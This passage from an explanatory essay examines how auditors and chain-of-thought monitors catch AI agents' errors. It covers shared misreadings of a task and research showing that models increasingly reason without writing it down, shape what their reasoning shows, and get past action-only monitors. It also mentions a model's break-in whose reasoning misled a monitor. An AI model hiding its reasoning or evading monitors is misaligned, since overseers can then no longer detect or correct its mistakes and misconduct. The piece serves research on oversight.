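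These comparisons introduce the outside record, the fresh contexts and the audits together, so they can't show how much the audits contributed. In one task, the agent working alone noticed that a dialog box was not responding but kept trying it for more than 400 steps. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failure and moved on to the missing evidence, which raised the score from 0.59 to 0.92. The record probably contributed at least as much to that gain as the auditor did.

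The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens, but catching errors early can reduce token use elsewhere. On 17 WeaveBench tasks involving games, Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher with LongHorizon-Harness and used about a third fewer tokens. Qwen also scored higher with the harness but used more than three times as many tokens, probably because a weaker model needs more rounds of correction. Audits can't supply an ability the model lacks. Ma and colleagues also found smaller gains, and some losses, on short analytical tasks.

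### When the monitor shares the misreading

The auditor does not depend on the executor's account of the work, but it reads the same task description, along with the contract the manager wrote from it. In most of the tests, all three roles also used the same model. The roles could therefore misread the task in the same way, though Ma and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

At the invoice firm, the auditor could catch an executor that had sent only 30 of the 31 messages, or had read 4 December as 12 April. But the auditor would approve reminders to regular customers who were still within their two extra weeks to pay, because that allowance isn't in anything it reads.

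A better monitor would still miss errors that come from a misreading it shares with the agent. If four of the ten errors in the false-alarm example came from such a misreading, the monitor could catch at most six. A different model might avoid mistakes peculiar to the agent's model, but almost any reader would take "overdue" to mean past the due date. To catch these errors, the monitor needs information from outside the agent's starting context.

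The user's own examples are one source. The owner could name a few customers who should get a reminder and a few who should not. If the second list includes a regular customer who is ten days late, the agent's plan conflicts with it, even though the owner never stated the rule. The examples have to come from the user, because an agent would base its own on the misreading. They also have to cover the point in dispute, just as only a test with a refund could expose the faulty billing code in the programming experiment.

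A monitor could use a list of current requirements, like the one StateForge keeps, to detect that the agent is following an instruction the user has withdrawn. The list would not help with the two extra weeks, because the owner never mentioned them.

The environment can contain information that nobody thought to mention. The firm's old emails, for example, would show that regular customers had never received a reminder in the first two weeks. Past practice is a less certain guide than the connection test that would have exposed the open internet in Anthropic's security tests, because the owner may have decided to be stricter. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the owner, not to cancel the reminders.

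### How far monitors can rely on visible reasoning

A monitor might also find a misreading in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) notes that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If the agent writes that it will treat every invoice past its due date as overdue, a monitor can compare this with the owner's examples before any email goes out.

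An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did when Anthropic ran one on the record of Claude Mythos 5's break-in. A sensible precaution is to have the monitor judge the agent's actions and their results before it reads the reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which a weak monitor may fail to do. If each condition independently held 90% of the time, all five would hold only about 59% of the time.

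Recent evidence suggests that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

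One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written reasoning. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling what their reasoning showed when researchers asked them to, and they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

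OpenAI researchers now expect monitoring to get harder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved with better pretraining (the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text) and with some changes to the models' architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write.

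Wang and colleagues call these two measures imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do. Still, their conclusion is more credible because it is unwelcome to OpenAI, which relies on monitoring when it argues that its models are safe. In a forum post from 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that better pretraining improves the reasoning that models do without writing it out.

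Much of this research is about agents that might hide misconduct, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also lists mistakes among the things a monitor should detect. An agent that honestly misreads a request isn't hiding anything, but its written reasoning may still not show the misreading. Taking "overdue" in its ordinary sense requires hardly any reasoning, so the agent may never write that interpretation down. GPT-5.4, for example, did not mention its wrong guess about the badges in HiL-Bench.

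凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This kind of monitoring is poorly suited to catching a misreading that happens in a single unstated step. The owner's examples or the firm's old emails would do more to expose it than a longer record of the agent's reasoning.
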